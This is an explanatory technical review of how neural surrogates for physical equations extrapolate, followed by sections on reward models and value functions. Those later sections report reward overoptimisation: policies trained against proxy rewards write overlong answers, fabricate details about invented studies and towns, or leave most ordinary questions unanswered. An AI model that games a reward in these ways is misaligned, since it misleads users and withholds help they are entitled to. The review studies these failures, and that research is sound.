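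The size of the error from a new frequency depends on the equation. On the heated rod, a six-hump shape has lost 98% of its height by the time the one-hump shape has lost 10%, so a surrogate that wrongly outputs zero for the six-hump part of a mixture soon makes only a small error. Waves on a string don't fade. If they travel at constant speed $c$, the factor for the $n$-hump shape is $g_n(t)=\cos(n\pi ct)$. At $ct=0.7$, the factors for the first five shapes are −0.59, −0.31, 0.95, −0.81 and 0. The sixth is 0.81, which a surrogate would have difficulty predicting unless it had learned the cosine rule.

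In *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, Xie and Luo (2026) tested a harder version of this problem, in which the wave speed varies from place to place. Their surrogates predicted the wave at one fixed later time from its starting shape and the wave speeds. An FNO trained on low-frequency starting shapes had an error of 0.20 on similar shapes. When the starting shapes also contained higher frequencies, its error was 1.36, which is worse than predicting no wave at all.

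One might expect that the FNO failed because it discards high frequencies. Xie and Luo checked this by changing how many frequencies each layer keeps:

| Frequencies kept | Familiar frequencies | New high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.21 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 1.47 |

Keeping more frequencies slightly increased the error. An FNO learns a separate matrix for each frequency, and the training data contained little information about what the matrices for the highest frequencies should do, so their outputs could add errors. The errors also spread over many medium and high frequencies, not just the added ones, probably because the network's nonlinear steps mix frequencies.

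Xie and Luo also trained a DeepONet, which had a higher error on familiar shapes but degraded more gradually. This is consistent with Shikhman's stress tests, in which the ranking of models changed. All of Xie and Luo's results come from one random seed, so small differences, such as that between 1.30 and 1.47, might not appear with other seeds. They also report that the FNO stayed accurate when the wave speeds became smoother or rougher than in training. But its error on that test was 0.06, compared with its ordinary error of 0.20, so the test cases were probably easier. *APEX* (2026) notes that most earlier work on predicting waves at new frequencies stayed within the training range.

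### Finer grids

In zero-shot super-resolution, a surrogate runs on a finer grid than any it was trained on, so it may also have to predict new frequencies. A grid with 16 points along each side can show waves of at most 8 cycles. On that grid, a wave of 13 cycles has the same values as an upside-down wave of 3 cycles. This confusion of a fast wave with a slow one is called aliasing.

In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the grid from that of the frequencies. They used Burgers' equation, the Navier–Stokes equations, and the equation for Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through porous ground. In one set of tests, they changed the grid but filtered the data to keep the frequencies the same. In the other, they changed the frequencies and kept the grid. FNOs failed both sets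 of tests.

The failure on a new grid is surprising, because the finer grid contained no finer detail to predict. A likely cause is the FNO's nonlinear steps, which Sakarvadia and colleagues mention as a known source of aliasing. For example, squaring a wave of 5 cycles produces a wave of 10. On a 16-point grid this looks like a wave of 6 cycles, and training can adjust the later layers to correct for it. On a 32-point grid the wave keeps its true frequency, so the same correction introduces an error.

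Spectral bias doesn't easily explain the direction of the errors. A network biased too strongly toward slowly varying functions would leave out high frequencies, but the FNOs often added too much high-frequency content, even when the test data had none. In the Navier–Stokes rollouts, these errors built up from step to step.

*Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* proves that, without further assumptions, no method can solve the problem. In the paper's example, one training pair is enough to learn the output perfectly at the points of the coarse grid. On a grid $m$ times finer, the mean squared error can still be at least

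$$\frac{a^2}{4}\Bigl(1-\frac1m\Bigr),$$

however many examples the method gets. The inputs in this example have absolute values between $a$ and 1. The factor $1-1/m$ is the share of points on the fine grid that are new. The true outputs at those points can be anything in a certain range, so the training data give no information about them. For $a=1$ and a grid four times finer, the bound is 0.19.

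*Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* also shows that smoothness makes the problem solvable. Suppose that neither the true output nor the predicted one changes by more than $C d^{\alpha}$ over a distance $d$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If a new point lies at distance $d$ from a training point where the error is $\varepsilon$, then the error at the new point is at most

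$$\varepsilon+2Cd^{\alpha},$$

because the two outputs can each move away from their values at the training point by at most $Cd^\alpha$. Solutions of many heat-like equations are smooth in this sense. For those, a preference for slowly varying functions helps, because the true function varies slowly between grid points. It is the wrong preference for Burgers' equation without viscosity, whose solutions can have sudden jumps.

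Sakarvadia and colleagues also tested two proposed remedies. Adding an equation-residual loss made the FNOs less accurate, and giving it more weight made them worse. A CNO, which is designed to handle only a limited range of frequencies, matched the true solution up to the highest frequency in its training data. It avoided aliasing but produced almost none of the detail above that frequency.

Training on several grids worked better. FNOs did well on all four grid sizes when their training data included all four, even if most of the examples came from the coarsest grid, which takes the least compute. Training on only two sizes helped with those two, but not consistently with the others. As with the cyclones, a few relevant examples helped more than any change to the method.

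### Predicting the error from the frequencies

If a surrogate fails on frequencies that were missing from its training data, an engineer might be able to predict its error by checking the frequencies in a new input. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, tested this on Poisson's equation. For a heated plate with a repeating pattern, the exact solution divides each wave in the heat source by a number $\kappa$ that grows with the square of the wave's frequency. Dong and Cheng's surrogate learns a function $h(\kappa)$ to replace the exact factor $1/\kappa$. If $f_i$ is the size of wave $i$ in the heat source, the squared error in the slope of the predicted temperature is

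$$\sum_i \kappa_i\Bigl(\frac1{\kappa_i}-h(\kappa_i)\Bigr)^2|f_i|^2 .$$

The squared difference measures how wrong the surrogate is at each frequency, and $|f_i|^2$ measures how much of that frequency the new input contains. A large mistake at one frequency adds no error if the input doesn't contain that frequency.

Dong and Cheng trained the surrogate on heat sources with frequencies up to 12 and tested it on sources with frequencies up to 28. The error had a correlation of 0.94 with the size of the part of the source above 12, but only 0.31 with a score based on the frequencies seen in training. In another test, the inputs contained only frequencies from the training range but in different proportions, and the error had a correlation of 1.00 with a score that took account of the proportions.

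The perfect correlation is unsurprising, because for inputs within the training range the score is the error formula above. Computing the score also requires the exact factor $1/\kappa$, and an engineer who knows that factor doesn't need a surrogate. The correlation of 0.94 is more useful, because measuring the unfamiliar part of an input doesn't require the solution. But Dong and Cheng tested only their own surrogate, which treats each frequency separately. An FNO mixes frequencies, so the same measurement might predict its errors less well.

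The measurement would not have predicted the failures Fesser and colleagues found with Burgers' equation, because their PINNs failed at later times without any change to the starting profile. It also has no ready equivalent for an agent, since it is unclear whether goals have anything like a frequency.

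## Which inductive biases make extrapolation work?

A preference for slowly varying functions is a general inductive bias, and it suits some equations but not others. Researchers have also built surrogates around more specific knowledge, such as the governing equation itself or the fact that separate physical effects add up. Some of these surrogates have extrapolation errors a hundred times smaller than those of ordinary networks, but others do no better, even though the knowledge built into them is correct.

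### Enforcing the equation on a finer grid

A physics-informed neural operator learns from solver data and from an equation-residual loss, and the two can use different grids. In Li and colleagues' experiment on Burgers' equation, the solver data had 32 points in space and 25 in time, while the loss used a grid of 128 by 100. The loss needs no solutions on the finer grid because it only measures how far the network's own output violates the equation there.

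An FNO trained on the data alone had an error of 0.32% on the coarse grid and 3.76% on the fine one. Adding the equation loss reduced these errors to 0.17% and 0.38%. For Darcy flow, the data came from a grid of only 11 by 11 points, and the equation loss used a grid of 61 by 61. On a grid of 211 by 211, finer than either, adding the loss reduced the error from 9.46% to 1.58%. The equation supplies much of the information that coarse data lack about the solution between grid points.

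The third test, on a turbulent flow, is weaker evidence. The equation loss lowered the FNO's error from about 8.3% to about 6.0% on every grid, so this was a general improvement rather than better extrapolation. Some of the improvement may have come from extra inputs, since the equation loss was applied to 2,200 starting flows and only 800 of them had solver data.

Li and colleagues describe the equation loss as hard to optimise and warn that a finer grid can make training unstable. These problems may be why the equation loss made Sakarvadia and colleagues' FNOs less accurate.

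### Why knowing the equation is not enough

The PINNs that Fesser and colleagues tested made wrong predictions at time points where the training loss had never penalized violations of the equation. The heated rod shows how badly a network can violate an equation at such points, even if it satisfied that equation during training.

Take a rod that starts as a single hump with a peak of 1, in units where $\alpha\pi^2=1$. The temperature at the midpoint then falls as $e^{-t}$. Suppose a PINN trained up to $t=1$ fits this perfectly, and that its output afterwards continues in a straight line in time:

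$$\hat u(x,t)=e^{-1}(2-t)\sin(\pi x).$$

At $t=3$ the network gives −0.37 at the midpoint, while the true temperature is 0.05. The violation of the heat equation at that point is

$$\frac{\partial\hat u}{\partial t}-\alpha\frac{\partial^2\hat u}{\partial x^2}=-0.37-0.37=-0.74 .$$

A single check at $t=3$ would have exposed the mistake, but all the training points were before $t=1$.

Neural operators have the same problem with new inputs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable extrapolation of deep neural operators informed by physics or sparse observations*, trained DeepONets on smooth random curves and tested them on rougher ones. In most of the tests the curves typically changed over a distance of 0.5 in training and 0.2 afterwards, on an interval of length 1. These are the average errors on the rougher inputs:

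| Problem | Ordinary DeepONet | Equation enforced in training | New PINN for each input | DeepONet corrected for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrating a curve | 11.6% | 17.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Diffusion–reaction | 10.4% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Burgers' equation | 6.5% | 9.3% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Advection (transport by a flow) | 8.8% | 10.4% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

The DeepONets in the second column learned from the equation instead of solver data, but only for smooth inputs. On rough inputs they did no better than ordinary DeepONets, apart from a negligible difference on diffusion–reaction. The methods in the last two columns enforce the equation for the particular input they have to solve. Most of the gain comes from this step, and a PINN gets it even when starting from random weights. A trained DeepONet gives a better starting point and a somewhat lower final error, although the last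 column shows the best of several ways to retrain it.

The correction also worked under larger shifts. On the roughest advection inputs, the ordinary DeepONet had an error of 25.6% and the corrected one had an error of 3.2%. However, the correction requires a separate training run for each new input, which removes much of the speed that makes surrogates useful.

Enforcing the equation everywhere doesn't always work either. Li and colleagues tried to predict a flow that builds up slowly from near rest over 50 units of time. Without solver data, neither a PINN nor their own network got below 50% error, although the loss covered the whole period. Training has to carry information from the starting state to all later times, and the equation loss does this poorly. For the rod, a temperature of zero everywhere satisfies the heat equation and the boundary conditions, and only the initial condition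 rules it out. A network that starts correctly and then drops to zero violates the equation only during the drop. Training on 4,800 solver solutions reduced the error on the slow flow to 2.9%, and correcting the network for each new input lowered it to 1.8%.

### Using a few measurements instead

An engineer who doesn't know the equation may still be able to measure the new solution at a few points. Zhu and colleagues retrained their diffusion–reaction DeepONet on such measurements and its original training data, to preserve what it had learned. Twenty measurements reduced the error from 10.4% to 4.6%, and a hundred reduced it to 1.8%.

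A standard curve-fitting method that used only the twenty measurements had an error of 34.5%, so the DeepONet's prediction was still informative, even though it was wrong. With 200 measurements, the curve-fitting method had a lower error than the retrained DeepONet (0.6% against 1.3%), because that many measurements nearly determined this smooth solution.

Checking a prediction against the equation can also reveal errors. Zhu and colleagues calculated how strongly uncorrected predictions violated the equation and found much larger violations for inputs rougher than those in training. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, this check can catch a mistake that every network in the ensemble makes. But a prediction of zero temperature everywhere in the rod would pass unless the check also included the initial condition.

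DeepONets trained on rough curves were accurate on smoother ones, but not the other way round. On rougher inputs, the error grew approximately as the square of a distance between the training and test distributions. That distance is the same whichever distribution is used for training, so it isn't enough on its own to predict whether a surrogate will fail.

### Choosing a network that adapts well

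Correcting a network is cheaper if only its last layer has to change. Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, built this idea into a method called NOVA. The earlier layers learn from solver data and then stay fixed. For the rod, they would produce functions $f_1,\dots,f_N$, and the last layer would combine them into a temperature:

$$\hat u(x,t)=\sum_i\theta_i f_i(x,t).$$

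The violation of the heat equation is then

$$\sum_i\theta_i\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial t}-\alpha\frac{\partial^2 f_i}{\partial x^2}\right),$$

which is linear in the weights $\theta_i$. The initial and boundary conditions are linear in them too. Finding the best weights is therefore a least-squares problem,

$$\min_\theta\;\|A\theta-b\|^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

where each row of $A$ and $b$ holds one condition at one point, and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. A computer can solve this directly, without another round of gradient descent. Wei and colleagues put their nonlinear equations into the same form.

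NOVA also searches for a suitable architecture. It trains each candidate briefly, solves for the last layer on problems held back from training, and favours candidates that do well after this adjustment. In one search over 200 architectures, the ones with the lowest and the median training loss both did much worse on new problems than the one NOVA selected, which suggests that training loss was a poor guide to how well a network would adapt.

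Wei and colleagues tested three kinds of shift. In a diffusion–reaction system, the starting states were random noise in training and regular geometric patterns in the test. NOVA's error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the errors of an FNO and a U-Net (a common convolutional network) rose by orders of magnitude. In a fluid-flow problem, the training channels had one to three inlets and the test channels had four. In a nonlinear heat problem, the heat source took new mathematical forms in the test. NOVA's error was less than a tenth of a U-Net's on one form and less than a hundredth on two others.

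These ratios mostly reflect NOVA's access to the full equation and to the initial and boundary conditions of every new problem, whereas the FNO and the U-Nets learned only from data. Comparing NOVA's own candidates, which all had the equation, tests the architecture search more fairly. Those candidates still differed greatly, so the functions that the earlier layers learn must matter as well.

### Combining familiar effects

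*Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (Serrano, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is given less prior knowledge. It observes 16 snapshots of the new system instead of receiving the equation, and assumes that the system's rate of change is a sum of effects it has already learned.

The method starts from DISCO, an existing model in which a transformer takes a short stretch of a simulation and produces the weights of a smaller network, which predicts how that system changes. Each training simulation yields one small network, or operator. Serrano and colleagues collect these operators in a dictionary and search it for a combination that reproduces the 16 snapshots. The search begins with the best single operators, adds one more at a time, and keeps only the most accurate combinations. It stops at five operators, or earlier if another one improves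 the fit too little.

To add two effects, the method applies one operator for a short time and then the other. The heat equation shows how this can reach beyond the training range. Heat spreading at rate $\alpha_1$ for a time $\Delta t$, and then at rate $\alpha_2$ for the same time, multiplies the $n$-hump shape by

$$e^{-\alpha_1 n^2\pi^2\Delta t}\,e^{-\alpha_2 n^2\pi^2\Delta t}=e^{-(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)n^2\pi^2\Delta t}.$$

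Two rates from inside the training range thus act like one larger rate that may lie outside it. The result is exact here because the order of the two steps doesn't matter. When the order matters, applying half of the first step before the second and half after it reduces the error.

In one test, the training simulations contained either diffusion or transport by a flow, each with a coefficient of at most 1. Serrano and colleagues then raised one coefficient to between 1 and 3. The error fell from 0.77 with the original DISCO to 0.05 for faster flows, and from 0.16 to 0.002 for faster diffusion.

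They also tested new combinations of effects. For example, the training data contained pure diffusion and flows without viscosity, but never the two effects combined. On the combined problem, a case of the Navier–Stokes equations, the method had an error of 0.066, compared with 0.198 for the best competing method. The method was the most accurate on six of seven such combinations. On nonlinear transport with diffusion, a transformer called Zebra did better, with an error of 0.022 against 0.056.

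The assumption that effects add up also limits the method. All the training flows in the first test moved in the same direction, so no sum of them moves backwards, and five operators with speeds of at most 1 can't add up to a speed above 5. Like SINDy, which recovers the correct law only if its library includes the right terms, this method needs the right effects in its dictionary. The main experiments made these effects easier to find by deliberately keeping each one separate in the training data.

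### Does a network find Newton's law by itself?

Researchers can't build an unknown governing law into a model, so it would help if ordinary training found the law unaided. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. Its predictions of the next position accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation on new systems.

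Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, because he had found that planets move on ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains those ellipses and applies to many other problems. It gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system they gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

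They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits data, to describe the forces the transformer predicted. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. For one sample the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

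The comparison isn't quite even, because the transformer had to infer the planet's mass from the orbit or from the force examples, while the comparison model was given it. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit contains very little information about that mass because its acceleration doesn't depend on it. The difficulty of inferring mass may explain some of the error, but it doesn't easily explain formulas that leave out distance.

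### The inductive bias probe

The force experiment tests only one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also developed a general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a trained network generalizes from small amounts of new data.

Their simplest example is a marker on a line of five positions, which starts at position 1 and moves right, moves left or stays. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Suppose researchers give every position a random label of 0 or 1 and train the network further on a few labelled sequences. A network that keeps track of the position should give both sequences the same label, whichever label that is.

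Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after sequence $x$, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the network's answer after further training on a small dataset $D$. Over many random datasets and pairs of sequences, the probe measures

$$R=P\bigl(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr),$$

$$D_{\text{diff}}=1-P\bigl(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\bigr).$$

$R$ is high if the network treats equal states alike, and $D_{\text{diff}}$ is high if it distinguishes different ones. Both measures are needed because a network that gives the same output for every state has a perfect $R$.

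The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 on the five positions, on a scale from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. Yet the move it gave the highest probability was always legal. For the planets, Vafa and colleagues used a continuous version of the probe, and the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that the networks instead learn the distinctions their training task requires. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, its reconstruction was often wrong but still had the same legal next moves as the real board. The network had originally been trained to predict the next move, which doesn't require distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves. Networks that scored better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks that depended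 on the board, such as deciding which player had more pieces.

### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked what the orbit transformer was missing and added three inductive biases, none of which encodes the law of gravity.

Liu and colleagues began with smoothness in space. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of numbers, initially random. Neighbouring bins therefore started out unrelated, and training only partly corrected this. A linear readout of the learned numbers recovered the true coordinate with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate accurate distances or forces. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby points were similar from the start.

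This made rollouts less stable, and small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than the version with bins.

The improved network still represented ellipses better than forces. That changed only with the third bias, locality in time, which restricted the network to the two most recent positions. Newton's law allows a good prediction from just two. If $r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, then

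$$r_{i+1}\approx 2r_i-r_{i-1}+(\Delta t)^2a(r_i),\qquad a(r)=-GM\,\frac{r}{\|r\|^3},$$

where $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the sun. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the acceleration $a$. A network that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse through them and continue along it.

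Liu and colleagues checked which quantities they could read from the networks' internal values with a linear formula:

| Positions the network sees | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $R^2\approx0.999$ | $R^2\approx0.9$ |
| 100 | $R^2\approx0.9$ | $R^2\approx0.998$ |

The network with the longer memory, which fits ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately, probably because an error in one position matters less when there are a hundred positions. Anyone choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have picked it.

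This is good evidence that locality changes what a network represents, but it doesn't yet show that locality improves extrapolation. Liu and colleagues only speculate that the force-based network will do better in radically new situations. Vafa and colleagues also point out that reading out a network's internal values can't show which of several readable quantities the network uses.

The new setting was also easier because every orbit had the same sun. If the sun's mass varied, two positions would no longer determine the acceleration, and the network would need at least a third. Vafa and colleagues varied the masses, so remembering two positions might not have been enough in their experiment.

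### Matching the bias to the shift

An inductive bias helps extrapolation when it matches something that stays the same in the new situation. Locality in time, for example, helps if a passing object briefly pushes a planet onto a different ellipse. The law of gravity hasn't changed, so the two-position network should predict correctly as soon as both positions come from after the push. At that point, the network with a hundred positions would still have to fit one ellipse to parts of two. Locality hurts if the planet instead orbits a heavier sun. The two-position network would keep using the old sun's gravity and couldn't detect the difference, while the longer sequence at least contains evidence of it.

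The same applies to the governing equation. NOVA could handle new heat sources because someone supplied the heat equation and it still held. But copper melts at 1,085 °C, so a surrogate that enforces the ordinary heat equation on a copper rod at 3,000 °C would accurately solve an equation that no longer describes the rod. A check for violations of that equation wouldn't detect the error.

The graph networks with a built-in minimum also extrapolated well because the rule for shortest paths is the same on every graph. The CoinRun agent's preference for the end of the level failed because the coin's position changed. Designers who want a goal to generalize therefore need to know what the intended behaviour has in common across situations. Training a language model on the reasons for its behaviour is one way to try to teach it this, but these designers have no equation to enforce in a new situation,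 as NOVA's designers do.

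## What happens when the goal is itself a fitted function?

Designers who can't write down what they want as a formula often train a network to estimate it. A reward model learns from human judgements to predict how highly people would rate an output. A value function learns to predict how much reward an agent will collect. Both are surrogates and can be wrong outside their training data.

Using such a network as a goal adds a danger, because an optimiser looks for the inputs with the highest scores, including those that score highly only because the network overestimates them. An engineer who runs a surrogate on new rods doesn't select the rods for the surrogate's errors in this way. Underestimates do less harm, because the optimiser avoids underestimated inputs and at worst misses a good one.

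### When longer always looks better

Most reward models for chatbots learn from comparisons. A person reads two answers, $y$ and $y'$, to a prompt $x$ and picks the better one. Training adjusts the reward model $\hat r$ so that

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y')=\sigma\bigl(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\bigr)$$

fits these choices, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. The chatbot, or policy, then learns by reinforcement learning to give answers that $\hat r$ scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

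Suppose the answers in the comparisons have between 100 and 400 words, and ratings in that range rise by one point per 100 words. A reward model that continues this line gives an answer of $L$ words a score of $L/100$. Suppose also that readers lose patience after 400 words, so the true rating of a longer answer is $4-(L-400)/400$. At 4,000 words the reward model gives 40 points, and readers would give −5. If the policy can write up to 4,000 words, training pushes it towards the length at which the reward model is most wrong. If the score levelled off at 4 instead, training would not push the policy beyond 400 words.

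Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) discuss a similar hypothetical case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would prefer short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar problem with apologies, which a reward model had accidentally learned to score highly.

The direction of the bias also varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models score correct solutions to school maths problems higher than incorrect ones. An older model did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy, but only 50% of the time when it was concise. Four newer models all did better when the correct solution was concise.

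### How far optimisation can go

Gao and colleagues measured the damage by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

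They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. With $d$ as its square root, the gain in gold reward under best-of-$n$ sampling was close to

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance, although the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$.

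Random errors alone wouldn't produce this decline. If the proxy score were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward would still rise, at half the rate of the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem.

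Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on comparisons and found that their over-optimisation fits the same formula as in reinforcement learning.

More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in gold reward is at most

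$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit. In experiments with a much larger gold model, the best achievable gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that quantity by only 40%. The theory assumes that comparisons carry no information about answers that nobody compared, so it leaves out extrapolation, and the good fit doesn't show how well the reward models generalize.

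### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Two reward models can be equally accurate on held-out comparisons and still lead a policy to behave very differently. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two reward models, one built on the language model Qwen and the other on Llama. Both reward models chose the better answer in 79.8% of held-out pairs. The researchers then asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about invented studies, laws and towns.

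Before training against either reward model, the policies made up details about 83–95% of the invented things and left 10–21% of the ordinary questions unanswered. Training against the Qwen reward model raised the rate of made-up details to 97–100%. Training against the Llama one lowered it to 17–30%, but those policies left 67–98% of the ordinary questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The Llama reward model therefore caused the larger change.

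This resembles the case of networks that perform equally well on their training data but disagree elsewhere, though the match is less close here. Two models that are each wrong on 20% of pairs can disagree on up to 40% of them, so comparing their individual choices might have revealed the difference. Between 41% and 66% of the policies' gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The gold reward levelled off instead of falling, which Wang, Du and colleagues attribute to a penalty on KL divergence.

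Neither reward model scored an answer differently when it repeated a user's mistake, and how often the policies did this hardly changed during training. The policies mainly developed the faults that earned extra reward.

High benchmark accuracy can also depend on superficial cues. In a standard set of maths problems, every correct answer had a box around the final result and every wrong one put it under a heading. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, and one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. They also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. With this training, the drop in accuracy when difficult chat examples were altered shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. More than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original examples, and accuracy on the altered ones rose only from 54.1% to 57.7%.

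Models that judge robots have similar problems. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), rewording the instruction made some general-purpose models switch between "success" and "failure" on more than half of the robots' attempts. Models trained specifically to give rewards were more consistent.

Optimisation doesn't always find a serious flaw. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, even as the policy's answers changed. But each run produced only 25,600 answers, a twelfth as many as in Wang, Du and colleagues' main runs, so the policy had fewer chances to find answers the judge overrated.

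### Forecasting the effect of a reward model

Designers can partly predict what a change to a reward model will do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, took several of the current policy's answers to each prompt and scored them with the old and new reward models. For a feature $f$, such as length, their forecast is

$$\text{change in } f\approx\kappa\,\operatorname{Cov}(f,\Delta r),$$

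where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores and $\kappa$ is a fitted constant. The covariance is an average over prompts, and it is positive if longer answers to the same prompt gain more from the edit.

For six deliberate edits, the forecast explained 82% of the change in length and formatting after 200 training steps. Two other edits lengthened answers so much that 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit, and the researchers excluded both edits from the analysis under rules set in advance.

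The same method could rank the edits by how much they would widen the gap between proxy and gold reward, but the forecast held only early in training. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast and actual rankings correlated at 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the deliberate edits had reversed, though the ranking of three real upgrades had not. The forecast relies on answers the policy gave before training, so it can become outdated as the policy changes. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the covariance later in training, it had sometimes grown or changed sign.

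### How a value function feeds on its own errors

A reward model scores what an agent has done, while a value function estimates what will follow. $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each later step counts a little less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ such as 0.99. In Q-learning, a common training method, the network moves its estimate towards the target

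$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the next state. The target therefore contains the network's own prediction. The maximum also favours overestimates. If ten actions are equally good and the network's errors are random, it selects the action with the largest upward error.

Suppose this adds an overestimate of 0.1 at every update. The next target passes on the old error, multiplied by $\gamma$, and adds another 0.1:

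$$e_{k+1}=\gamma e_k+0.1,\qquad e_k\to\frac{0.1}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the error reaches 6.3 after 100 updates and approaches 10 as updates continue. The errors add up in the same way as in a surrogate's rollout, with $\gamma$ in place of $L$.

An agent that keeps acting can correct such mistakes. It tries the overrated action and receives less reward than predicted, which lowers the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't do this. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave an agent a million steps of data from an expert controlling a simulated one-legged robot. The agent soon chose actions the expert had never taken, because its network overestimated their value. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task. In another test, two agents learned from the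 same data, which one of them had collected. The other did much worse.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was to let the agent choose only among actions similar to those in the data. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that even a value function from plain Q-learning can perform well under such a restriction. This suggests that the network's estimates were often good enough near the data, and that much of the harm came from searching for actions far from it.

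### Why the estimates can grow without limit

The calculation above assumes that each update adds the same error, so the total can't exceed 10. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, explain how real estimates can grow without limit. Let $x$ be a state and action from the data, and $x^*$ the next state with the action the network prefers there. The gap between prediction and target is $u=Q(x)-r-\gamma Q(x^*)$. Training changes $Q(x)$ to close the gap, but this also changes $Q(x^*)$. If the kernel $k$ measures how strongly a correction at one point affects another, a small step of size $\eta$ gives

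$$u_{\text{new}}=\bigl[1+\eta\bigl(\gamma k(x^*,x)-k(x,x)\bigr)\bigr]u .$$

The gap grows if $\gamma k(x^*,x)$ is larger than $k(x,x)$, because the target then moves away faster than the prediction approaches it.

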